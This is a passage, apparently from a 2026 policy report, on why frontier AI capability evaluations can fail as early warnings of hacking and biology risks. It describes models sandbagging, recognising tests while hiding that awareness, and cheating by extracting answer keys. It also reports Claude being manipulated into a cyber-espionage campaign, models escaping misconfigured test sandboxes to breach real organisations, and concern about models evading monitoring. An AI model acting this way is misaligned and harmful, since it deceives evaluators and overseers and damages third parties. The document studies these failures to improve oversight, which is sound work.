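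With the less sensitive tests, a company could use a dangerous model, and then its successors, for a year and a half before it had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the danger. Both values of *k* are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and found it too hard to work out how sensitive either set was. They also warn that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice; for instance, real tests sometimes find a danger that isn't there.

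The model is still useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget. Repeating a test adds nothing to *k*, because in the model it always gives the same result. Only tests of different abilities help. Bova and colleagues also give an example in which evaluators build good tests around the dangerous level but few beyond it. Sensitivity drops to 0.1 one unit past that level, and the scale ends four units later. Testers who began with a sensitivity of 2 then have about a 10 per cent chance of never noticing that the dangerous level has been passed, and those who began with 0.5 have a 40 per cent chance. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.5 throughout, the chance would have been about 8 per cent.

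They therefore advise evaluators to split their budget. If evaluators spend everything on abilities that models are about to gain, their estimate falls further behind the truth each year. If they spend everything on the dangerous level, they see no trend towards it and have no protection if they set that level too high. Evaluators who start late also have to spend more in less time, with less idea of where to look.

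The assumption of a single scale is the weakest part of the model. AISI found that one open-weight model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only the older Claude Opus 4.5 on the ranges. The two Claude models came out about three months apart, so the two results differ by less than one doubling. The difference is much larger across different kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of five to seven doublings. A model could therefore be far past the threshold for one danger while still years away from the threshold for another.

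Even within software, some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Evaluators can reduce the problem by keeping a separate scale for each danger, but this leaves out dangers that come from combinations of abilities. For example, a model that is mediocre at hacking and very good at impersonating an IT department may be more dangerous than either score suggests.

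### Alert thresholds

A company that waits until a test shows its model is dangerous will be too late to prepare. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, which it calls a critical capability level, so that staff have time to respond before a model reaches that level. METR's template has companies publish similar early warning thresholds, set low enough that a model scoring below them has almost certainly not reached the dangerous level.

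How far below depends on how often the company tests, how long it needs to respond and how fast ability is growing. Suppose a company tests every three months and needs six months to improve its security. In the worst case, a model narrowly misses the alert threshold on the day of a test and passes it the day after. The company finds out three months later and finishes its work six months after that. With a doubling every four months, ability has meanwhile grown by

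2^((3 + 6)/4) = 2^2.25 ≈ 4.8

The alert threshold must therefore be about one fifth of the dangerous level. If a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the alert threshold should be about 8 hours. The lower threshold is also more practical, because METR's tasks of May 2026 could have measured an 8-hour horizon but not a 40-hour one.

The answer changes quickly with the assumptions.

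| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to respond | Growth before the response is ready | Where the alert must sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.2-fold | 46% of the dangerous level |
| 4 months | 3 months | 6 months | 4.8-fold | 21% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 8-fold | 12.5% |
| 2 months | 3 months | 6 months | 23-fold | 4% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 24 months | 108-fold | 1% |

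METR's template requires a new evaluation at least every six months, as in the third row, and sooner if a model has used four times the effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested. The last row is closer to what hospitals and power companies would need if they took two years to harden their networks. An alert at 1 per cent of the dangerous level would go off for models that nobody considers a threat. Alert thresholds are therefore unsuitable for remedies that slow, and governments would have to begin the work based on a forecast.

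These figures also assume that a test always detects when a model passes the alert. If the tests have a sensitivity of 2, the model will be 1.15 doublings past the alert before detection is 90 per cent likely. That multiplies the margin by 2.2, so the alert must be set at about one tenth of the dangerous level instead of one fifth. The margin must be wider still to allow for errors in the score. METR says its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction.

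A wide margin can make an alert come too early. If a company plans for a doubling every four months but the doubling takes eight, an alert at one fifth of the dangerous level comes about 18 months before the danger. The company then pays for strict security long before it needs it, or its managers decide that the alert meant nothing and take the next one less seriously. A company has commercial reasons to set the alert level high, so somebody outside the company should check the arithmetic.

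### Forecasting a score before the test

Forecasts could give more notice than any test. Under METR's template, companies would work out how their models' evaluation scores rise with training compute. Before each larger training run, they would also write a case that the new model will not exceed a dangerous level of capability for which they have no safeguards. An outside organisation would have to approve the case. A regulator with both that forecast and a compute report would have some idea, before training began, of what the planned model could do.

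The recent record of such forecasts is poor. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI had recalculated its February estimate leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This showed that the estimate fitted the past data well, but not that the next two models would follow the same trend.

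The same caution applies to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalyses METR's data. Allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks changed the horizons' doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in those human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Past growth in the horizons is therefore better established than their present level. An alert threshold depends on both, and on future growth.

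Capability growth may also be speeding up without the public seeing it. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI for research, though Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The acceleration is clear only if one includes models that Anthropic has not released, so a forecaster who relied on public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed.

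Forecasts can also run too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks there than the trend implies, and that at OpenAI the 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters expected. METR's trend and Naam's findings can both be right, because benchmark tasks are tidier than research inside a company. Which matters more depends on the danger. Breaking into an undefended network resembles a benchmark task, so the faster trend is the safer guide. A months-long campaign against alert defenders is probably more like the messy work Naam describes.

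Overestimating the doubling time leaves officials with less time to prepare than they expect. Suppose an official judged in November 2025 that hacking ability was a quarter of the way to a dangerous level, or two doublings short of it. AISI's estimate of eight months per doubling would give the official 16 months to prepare, while the February estimate would give a little over nine.

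## Why evaluation results can be wrong

A forecast of when models will become dangerous can be no more accurate than the test scores it relies on. If a score is too low, a dangerous model looks safe and officials miss the warning. If it is too high, they may prepare for attacks that the model could not carry out. False alarms do damage, but missed warnings are worse when the harm would be catastrophic.

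### Too little effort

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to the set-up tested, unless it explains how the testers elicited the ability. A model that fails with a bare prompt often succeeds once testers give it tools and better instructions. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test records and what the model could have done.

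Part of the gap comes from the computing budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) raised the budget for six models on five hard benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
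| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The hacking results matter more here. On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models in AISI's data were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. These scores are therefore lower bounds on what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

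Newer models also make better use of large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget can understate progress. Suppose ability doubles from one model to the next, but the test captures 90 per cent of the first model's ability and only 60 per cent of the second's. The score rises by only a third (2 × 0.6/0.9 ≈ 1.33), and an official would conclude that progress had slowed.

Feedback can affect a model's score as much as budget does. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised scores by 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not. On three of the other benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference. Real attackers get this kind of feedback, so a hacking test without it may understate the danger.

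When a larger budget doesn't improve a model's results, the model may have reached its limit, or the testers may have stopped raising the budget too soon. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for attacking and defending networks, found that budget had almost no effect on the results of the model DeepSeek v4 Pro. It warns against concluding that the model can't use more, because the testers had capped its spending too low to measure much of the effect.

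### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging lowers a score however large the budget. A company could train a model to hide an ability from regulators, or try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it. A model could also hold back because it has worked out that a high score would count against it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's research blog, describes a test in which the company's o3 model learned that scoring above a set level would block its release. The released version of o3 underperformed in 10.8 per cent of samples, up from 1.7 per cent at an earlier stage of training. Ordinary tests contain no such warning, though a model could learn from published safety frameworks that high scores bring restrictions.

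*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to find out whether testers could detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, the same number it would have got by flagging every model.

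Training on one correct worked example of the test task restored both sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes raised the normal models' scores too, which made it a poor way to detect sandbagging. That is acceptable to a regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model is, because the higher score is the one that matters. A suitable example may be harder to get, since examples from other tasks didn't help and the investigators took theirs from a stronger model. Testers of the most advanced model have no stronger model to take one from, and nobody should write an example for some weapons tasks.

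The contest involved few models and only one team of investigators, so it can't show how often detection fails in general. Training the models directly to sandbag may also have made them harder to detect than a model that learned to sandbag by accident, and easier to restore to full performance than one that sandbagged in pursuit of a goal.

Another way to detect sandbagging comes from clinics that examine patients who may be faking memory loss. On 200 questions with four options each, a person who knows nothing will get about 50 right and almost never fewer than 32. Someone who scores 20 must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small models told to underperform. The models tended to favour one position in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answer. A model that always picks the second option scores about 25 per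 cent if the correct answers are evenly spread, so it looks as if it doesn't know the answers.

More capable models seem better at holding back when asked to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which prompts gave models a target score below their usual one. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to these prompts. The experiment doesn't show how often models would hold back without being asked.

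### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might deliberately underperform on a capability test (sandbagging) or behave unusually well on a test of how it tends to behave. Recognizing a test can also help a model score higher. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test called BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key.

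Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through a stage of training meant to improve its capabilities, before it had any safety training. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The share of samples from these tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during this stage. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the rise is a reason to doubt propensity results more than hacking scores. But o3 also came to reason more often about graders and oversight in general on both types of test.

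Earlier work on the released o3 found that recognising a test changed how often the model misbehaved. During the training stage, however, misbehaviour in many of the alignment tests stayed high or increased even as the model reasoned more about oversight. One test gave the model a reason to falsify records. Between the end of that stage and the released model, misbehaviour in this test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and written reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

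Asking models directly gives a fuller measure of what they can recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models sort 746 records of conversations and coding sessions into tests and real use. Given one randomly chosen record of each type, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did better than its predecessors. The study shows that models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or act on it.

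How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six open models. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 per cent of tests, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Forkast reports that in Apollo Research's tests, such mentions fell from 43 per cent of samples for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't show that the newer model recognises fewer tests.

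Researchers disagree about whether models get steadily better at recognizing tests as they get larger. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that they did across four families of open models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no smooth growth in two families, and in one of these, Gemma 2, the internal signal was weaker in larger models. Both studies measured how well researchers could read the distinction between tests and ordinary use from inside a model. The results from Li and colleagues are probably more relevant to a regulator, because they concern the models that companies are submitting for testing.

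### Cheating

A model that cheats can pass a task without having the ability the task was meant to measure. When AISI checked five models for cheating in its hacking tests, it found that all of them had tried it. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent, while Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 per cent, according to The Decoder. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often showed no trace of it.

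When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such runs.

| How METR scored the cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
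| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Scoring a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly. Discarding it removes the evidence from several of the long tasks that matter most. Scoring it as a success treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work. That is wrong for most software jobs but less clearly wrong for hacking, where breaking a system's rules is the skill being tested. The highest reading is more than four doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

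METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but because the outside test failed, METR had to rely partly on the developer's own results to reach it.

### Obstacles the test leaves out

Even an accurate score can overstate the danger if real harm requires work that the test doesn't cover. Suppose an attack has five stages and a benchmark covers three of them. A model that succeeds at each of those three 90 per cent of the time completes the benchmark about 73 per cent of the time. If the other two stages, such as buying a restricted material and getting unfamiliar equipment to work, each succeed 20 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time.

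Results on computer tasks or written exams can be a poor guide to how well a model handles physical work. METR estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with 16 minutes for hacking on AISI's stricter measure. A biology exam tests knowledge but not the ability to handle living cells, and only a trial with people in a laboratory can measure how much a model helps them do the work.

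An incomplete test can underestimate or overestimate risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that chemical and biological evaluations generally examine one AI tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. It concludes that it is not yet known whether these evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a dangerous hidden ability.

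### Ceilings

A test stops measuring differences in capability once models pass nearly all of it. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks METR was using in May 2026 took people 16 hours or longer. A model with a true success rate of 55 per cent on tasks of that length would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.55⁵) of passing all five, so a perfect result doesn't rule out a model that fails almost half of such tasks. Running the same five tasks again would add little evidence about how the model does on others of that length.

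If a model still succeeds on the longest tasks, the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate lies beyond the data, and small changes in a few results can change that estimate greatly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end of one interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

The suite can still show that a new model is much better than the others, but not by how much. Officials would know to look more closely, but not whether the danger is six months or two years away. The measure fails for the most capable models, which are the ones an early warning is for. METR's longer tasks of November 2026 make it possible to measure more capable models for a while. If a new suite can measure horizons four times as long and models' horizons double every four months, models will outgrow it in about eight months.

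### Errors that more tests cannot fix

Luck affects individual results in both directions, and adding tests averages it out. An error common to all the tests stays however many there are. If *r* is the typical random error of one test, *s* is the shared error and *n* is the number of tests, the typical error of their average is

√(*s*² + *r*²/*n*)

If *r* is 20 points and *s* is 10, the error is about 14 points with four tests, about 11 with 16, and just over 10 with 100, so the last 84 tests reduce the error by only about one point.

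METR's data contain both types of error. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, its intervals for recent models became much narrower. But every model's score also depends on the same uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take people, and testing a model more often on the same tasks would not correct those estimates. Some tasks probably take people less time than estimated, which makes models that pass them seem more capable than they are. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for this could lower the 50 per cent horizons of leading models by about 30 per cent, but it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

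Sandbagging would also make tests wrong in the same way. The detection rates that Bova and colleagues calculated assume that each new test gives another chance to catch a dangerous model. If a model deliberately underperforms on all of them, the extra tests make evaluators more confident that it is safe but give them no more evidence.

An error shared across models matters less when measuring growth from one model to the next, unless the error changes as models improve, as the budget error does.

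| Source of error | Usual effect | Does it get worse as models improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Either direction | No, except near a ceiling |
| Small budget | Too low | Yes, on several benchmarks |
| Sandbagging | Too low | Stronger models can do it better; whether they do it more is unclear |
| Recognising the test | Either direction | Probably, in the leading closed models |
| Cheating | Too high | Evidence conflicts |
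| Missing obstacles | Too high as a forecast of harm | Perhaps not, if models learn to overcome them |
| Ceiling | No reliable score | Yes |

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that cheating has increased, but in AISI's tests the model cheated slightly less often than GPT-5.4. A fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch it. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

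### Who chooses the test

Developers usually choose the tests, the testing budgets and the scores that count as dangerous. They also lose money if a result delays a release, which gives them an incentive to test less thoroughly. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a thorough test would put its new model over an alert threshold, and that the resulting delay would cost $100 million. The expected cost of delay is then $30 million with the thorough test, but $15 million with a weaker test that would catch the danger only half the time. If the law requires companies to report results but not to test, the company can avoid this cost entirely by skipping the test.

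These invented figures leave out reasons to test well. A company may fear lawsuits, lost customers or harm to its own systems, and its staff may care about safety for its own sake. Leading companies run tests that no law requires. But a duty to report results gives a company a reason to test less, and that reason is strongest when the company suspects the result will be bad.

A company can lower its model's score without lying. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, using a budget of 1 million tokens instead of 10 million lowered FrontierMath scores by about 12 points on average, and a company could report that budget openly. Safety frameworks leave such choices open. Stelling and colleagues gave one developer's framework 75 per cent for explaining how its elicitation would match the efforts of real attackers. The framework listed further training, better tools and several agents working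 together, but it did not specify how much computation the company would use for the further training.

Comparing companies by their evaluation results can be misleading. If one company tests thoroughly and finds a dangerous ability while another tests lightly and finds nothing, the more careful company looks more dangerous. Regulators would need to know how thoroughly each company tested before deciding which one to worry about.

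### Minimum tests, outside evaluators and regular reports

A law could set minimum tests for each serious danger, with a required number of attempts and range of budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores at several budgets, which would show whether a model was still improving when the test ended. Taylor and colleagues recommend training models on examples of the test task to remove possible sandbagging. Both groups' experiments are good evidence that these methods can recover ability that a less thorough test would miss, but they don't show how companies would respond to a legal minimum. Some might do only the minimum, or train their models to do well on the published tests for good behaviour. Officials would have to keep some tasks secret and replace tests as models reached the maximum scores.

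Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to want a low score, and they are freer to decline to give an assessment than a developer with a launch date. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and to a version with its safeguards removed for its work on the model, and it published a result that showed the limits of its own test. Heidari and colleagues mention another outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

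An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish is only partly independent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law could remove that veto while protecting trade secrets.

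Evaluators may also need access to more than a model's outputs. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception need to examine a model's internals, because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests that only observe what the model does. The contest run by Taylor and colleagues partly supports this, since examining internal activity worked better than reading transcripts. But it also produced false accusations, so internal access would help evaluators without making their verdicts reliable.

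A test just before release may come months after the company's own staff started using the model, and it comes when the company has the most to lose from a bad result. If companies had to report every three months on their most capable models, released or not, they could not avoid a report by postponing a launch. They could also retest older models with better methods. On AISI's industrial hacking range, a later version of Mythos Preview completed an attack that the earlier one had failed, which shows why repeated testing matters.

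METR says tests before deployment cannot establish whether training is teaching models to evade a company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. METR learned of some of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour from incidents that OpenAI had found while monitoring internal use. A quarterly report could include such incidents alongside evaluation scores. Companies would still need to report sharp improvements in a model sooner, because officials could otherwise wait almost three months to learn of them.

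## Whether evaluation reports came before real harm

A test score can be inaccurate and still give useful warning if it comes early enough. The public record on hacking and biology is now long enough to compare four dates: when testers reported the ability, when a developer first declared that a model had reached or might have reached a dangerous level, when someone first caused harm using the ability, and when a government acted.

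### Hacking in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed intrusions.

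The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

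AISI had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, well before the campaign, but testing an ability is not the same as reporting that it has become dangerous. When Anthropic announced the campaign in November, it said it had "recently argued" that models had become useful for real hacking, based on evaluations in which their ability doubled in six months. That wording leaves it unclear whether Anthropic made the argument before September.

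The clearest public warning before the espionage campaign was an incident report on misuse that Anthropic published on 27 August. It included a case from June in which an attacker used Claude for intrusions but directed it closely. That case was a precursor of the campaign, since both involved people talking Claude into attacking real networks. Readers had around three weeks before Anthropic detected the larger campaign, and possibly less before the campaign began.

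When Anthropic detected the campaign, no developer had yet declared a model dangerous at hacking under its own safety framework in the way OpenAI later did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published almost five months later on 5 February 2026, was the company's first to treat a model as "High" in cybersecurity, and it did so as a precaution. The designation wasn't late for GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model from a different company, but anyone who waited for such a designation before taking AI hacking seriously would have done so only after the campaign.

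One likely reason is that attackers can succeed with a less reliable model than one that meets the 80 per cent success rate AISI uses to measure its hacking horizon. The espionage group chose about 30 targets and broke into a handful. People made the important decisions and discarded invented results, so the group could use a model that would fail a test of independent, reliable hacking.

### Hacking in 2026

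Publishing a finding late can also shorten the warning it gives. In February, AISI internally cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking from eight months to 4.7 months, but it didn't publish the new figure until May, after two more models had exceeded it. Some British officials may have had the figure in February, since AISI is a government body. A hospital planning its defences around the public figure would have had three months' less notice.

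Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to AISI, it solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, about a month later, a newer version of the same model doubled the success rate to six attempts out of ten.

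OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had by then become the second model to complete the range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, developers can give a model strong hacking skills without meaning to, so they have to test for those skills even in models not trained for security work.

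On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, a public store of Python software, ran on 15 systems. Google's models also carried out unauthorised breaches between April and July, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

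| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic identifies an attacker closely directing Claude | Incident |
| September 2025 | Anthropic detects the espionage campaign | Incident |
| November 2025 | AISI estimates a doubling every eight months | Evaluation |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" | Designation |
| April 2026 | AISI tests Mythos Preview | Evaluation |
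| April to July 2026 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models breach real systems | Incidents |
| 2 June 2026 | US executive order on advanced AI and security | Government response |
| 12 June 2026 | US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government response |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI designates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" | Designation |

AISI published its results for Mythos Preview about three months before the Hugging Face breach. The results were for a different company's model, but after GPT-5.5 matched them, it was reasonable to expect other leading models to do the same. The order is less clear for Anthropic's own breaches, because the earliest happened in the same month as the Mythos Preview results.

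Even where the evaluation came first, it covered only part of the danger. AISI showed that a model told to attack a weakly defended network could take it over. The July breach also required agents that would attack a company without being told to, and a test environment that failed to contain them. A security team at Hugging Face could have read AISI's results in April and concluded that criminals would soon have better tools, but it would have had much less reason to expect an attack from OpenAI's own test.

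### When the test causes the harm

Several of the 2026 breaches happened during evaluations, so in those cases the tests caused the harm rather than warning of it. Strong elicitation, such as switching off a model's safeguards, makes a low score more convincing evidence that the model lacks a capability, but it also makes an escape more dangerous. If a model is as capable as its developer fears, a thorough hacking test is one of the riskier ways to use it.

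Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access and began live monitoring of web-search tests that still need a connection. Those steps should make another breach less likely, but a developer that runs fewer tests also learns less. Building a better sandbox or a convincing imitation of the internet would preserve more of that information, though it costs more money.

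*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release and from outside the company, so risks from a developer's internal systems get little scrutiny. It argues for giving evaluators access to a developer's staff, documents and systems, much like an employee's. An evaluator with that access might have noticed that a supposedly isolated test had a way out.

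### Biology

In biology, warnings came before any known harm, as no attack made possible by AI is publicly known. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* said in February 2025 that the company's models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology. Both companies called these decisions precautions and did not claim to have shown that the models were dangerous.

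The 2026 assessments are more worrying, though they concern a different kind of user. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
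| Testers report on the ability | AISI tests from 2023 | OpenAI's warning, February 2025 |
| First designation by a leading developer | February 2026 | May 2025 |
| First known harm | June 2025 | None publicly known |
| US government acts on this danger in particular | June 2026 | October 2023 |

The last date in the biology column is for the 2023 executive order, which set a lower compute threshold for biological models. Officials acted on a forecast, well before any developer announced that its models were approaching a dangerous level.

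The biology column could reflect either successful early warning or mistaken warnings. The companies added safeguards when they made the designations. If nobody has since used their models to make a weapon, the safeguards may have stopped someone, the models may never have been much help, or nobody may have tried.

Waiting longer will settle the matter only slowly. Suppose the designations were right, and unprotected models would lead to one attack every five years on average. The chance of no attack in 18 months would then be exp(−0.3), or 74 per cent. If the safeguards prevent half of the attacks, it rises to exp(−0.15), or 86 per cent. If the designations were false alarms, it is 100 per cent. Suppose someone began by thinking the last two cases equally likely. After the past 18 months without an attack, they should raise the chance of a false alarm from 50 per cent to about 54 per cent.

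These rates are invented, but any rare disaster gives a similar result. The problem is less severe for hacking, because attempts are common enough for a developer to count how many its safeguards block.

### A trial with 153 novices

An experiment can measure how much help a model gives before any attack happens. In the one randomised laboratory trial of this question, 153 novices attempted a sequence of biological laboratory tasks, some with AI help and some without. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

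This is the best evidence so far that the 2025 designations were more cautious than necessary, at least for beginners. The trial used models from mid-2025, the same period as the designations, and required people to do the physical work that written tests leave out.

But the percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the difference is about one person. A rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of AI help runs from about a fifth of the unaided success rate to nearly three times that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. Counting completed sequences is also a coarse measure, like counting complete takeovers of AISI's network, because it doesn't show whether AI help got people further before they failed.

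The trial also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. If their usefulness in a laboratory had doubled every four months, as the length of the software tasks they can complete has, it would have grown about 16-fold in 16 months. No evidence shows that it has grown that fast, and practical skill with cells and equipment may improve much more slowly. But no trial with 2026 models has been published, and the June assessment of Mythos 5 concerned well-resourced attackers, who are likely to have skills that the novices in this trial lacked.

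### The June suspension

The strongest government response to a warning so far came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations doing defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter using export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

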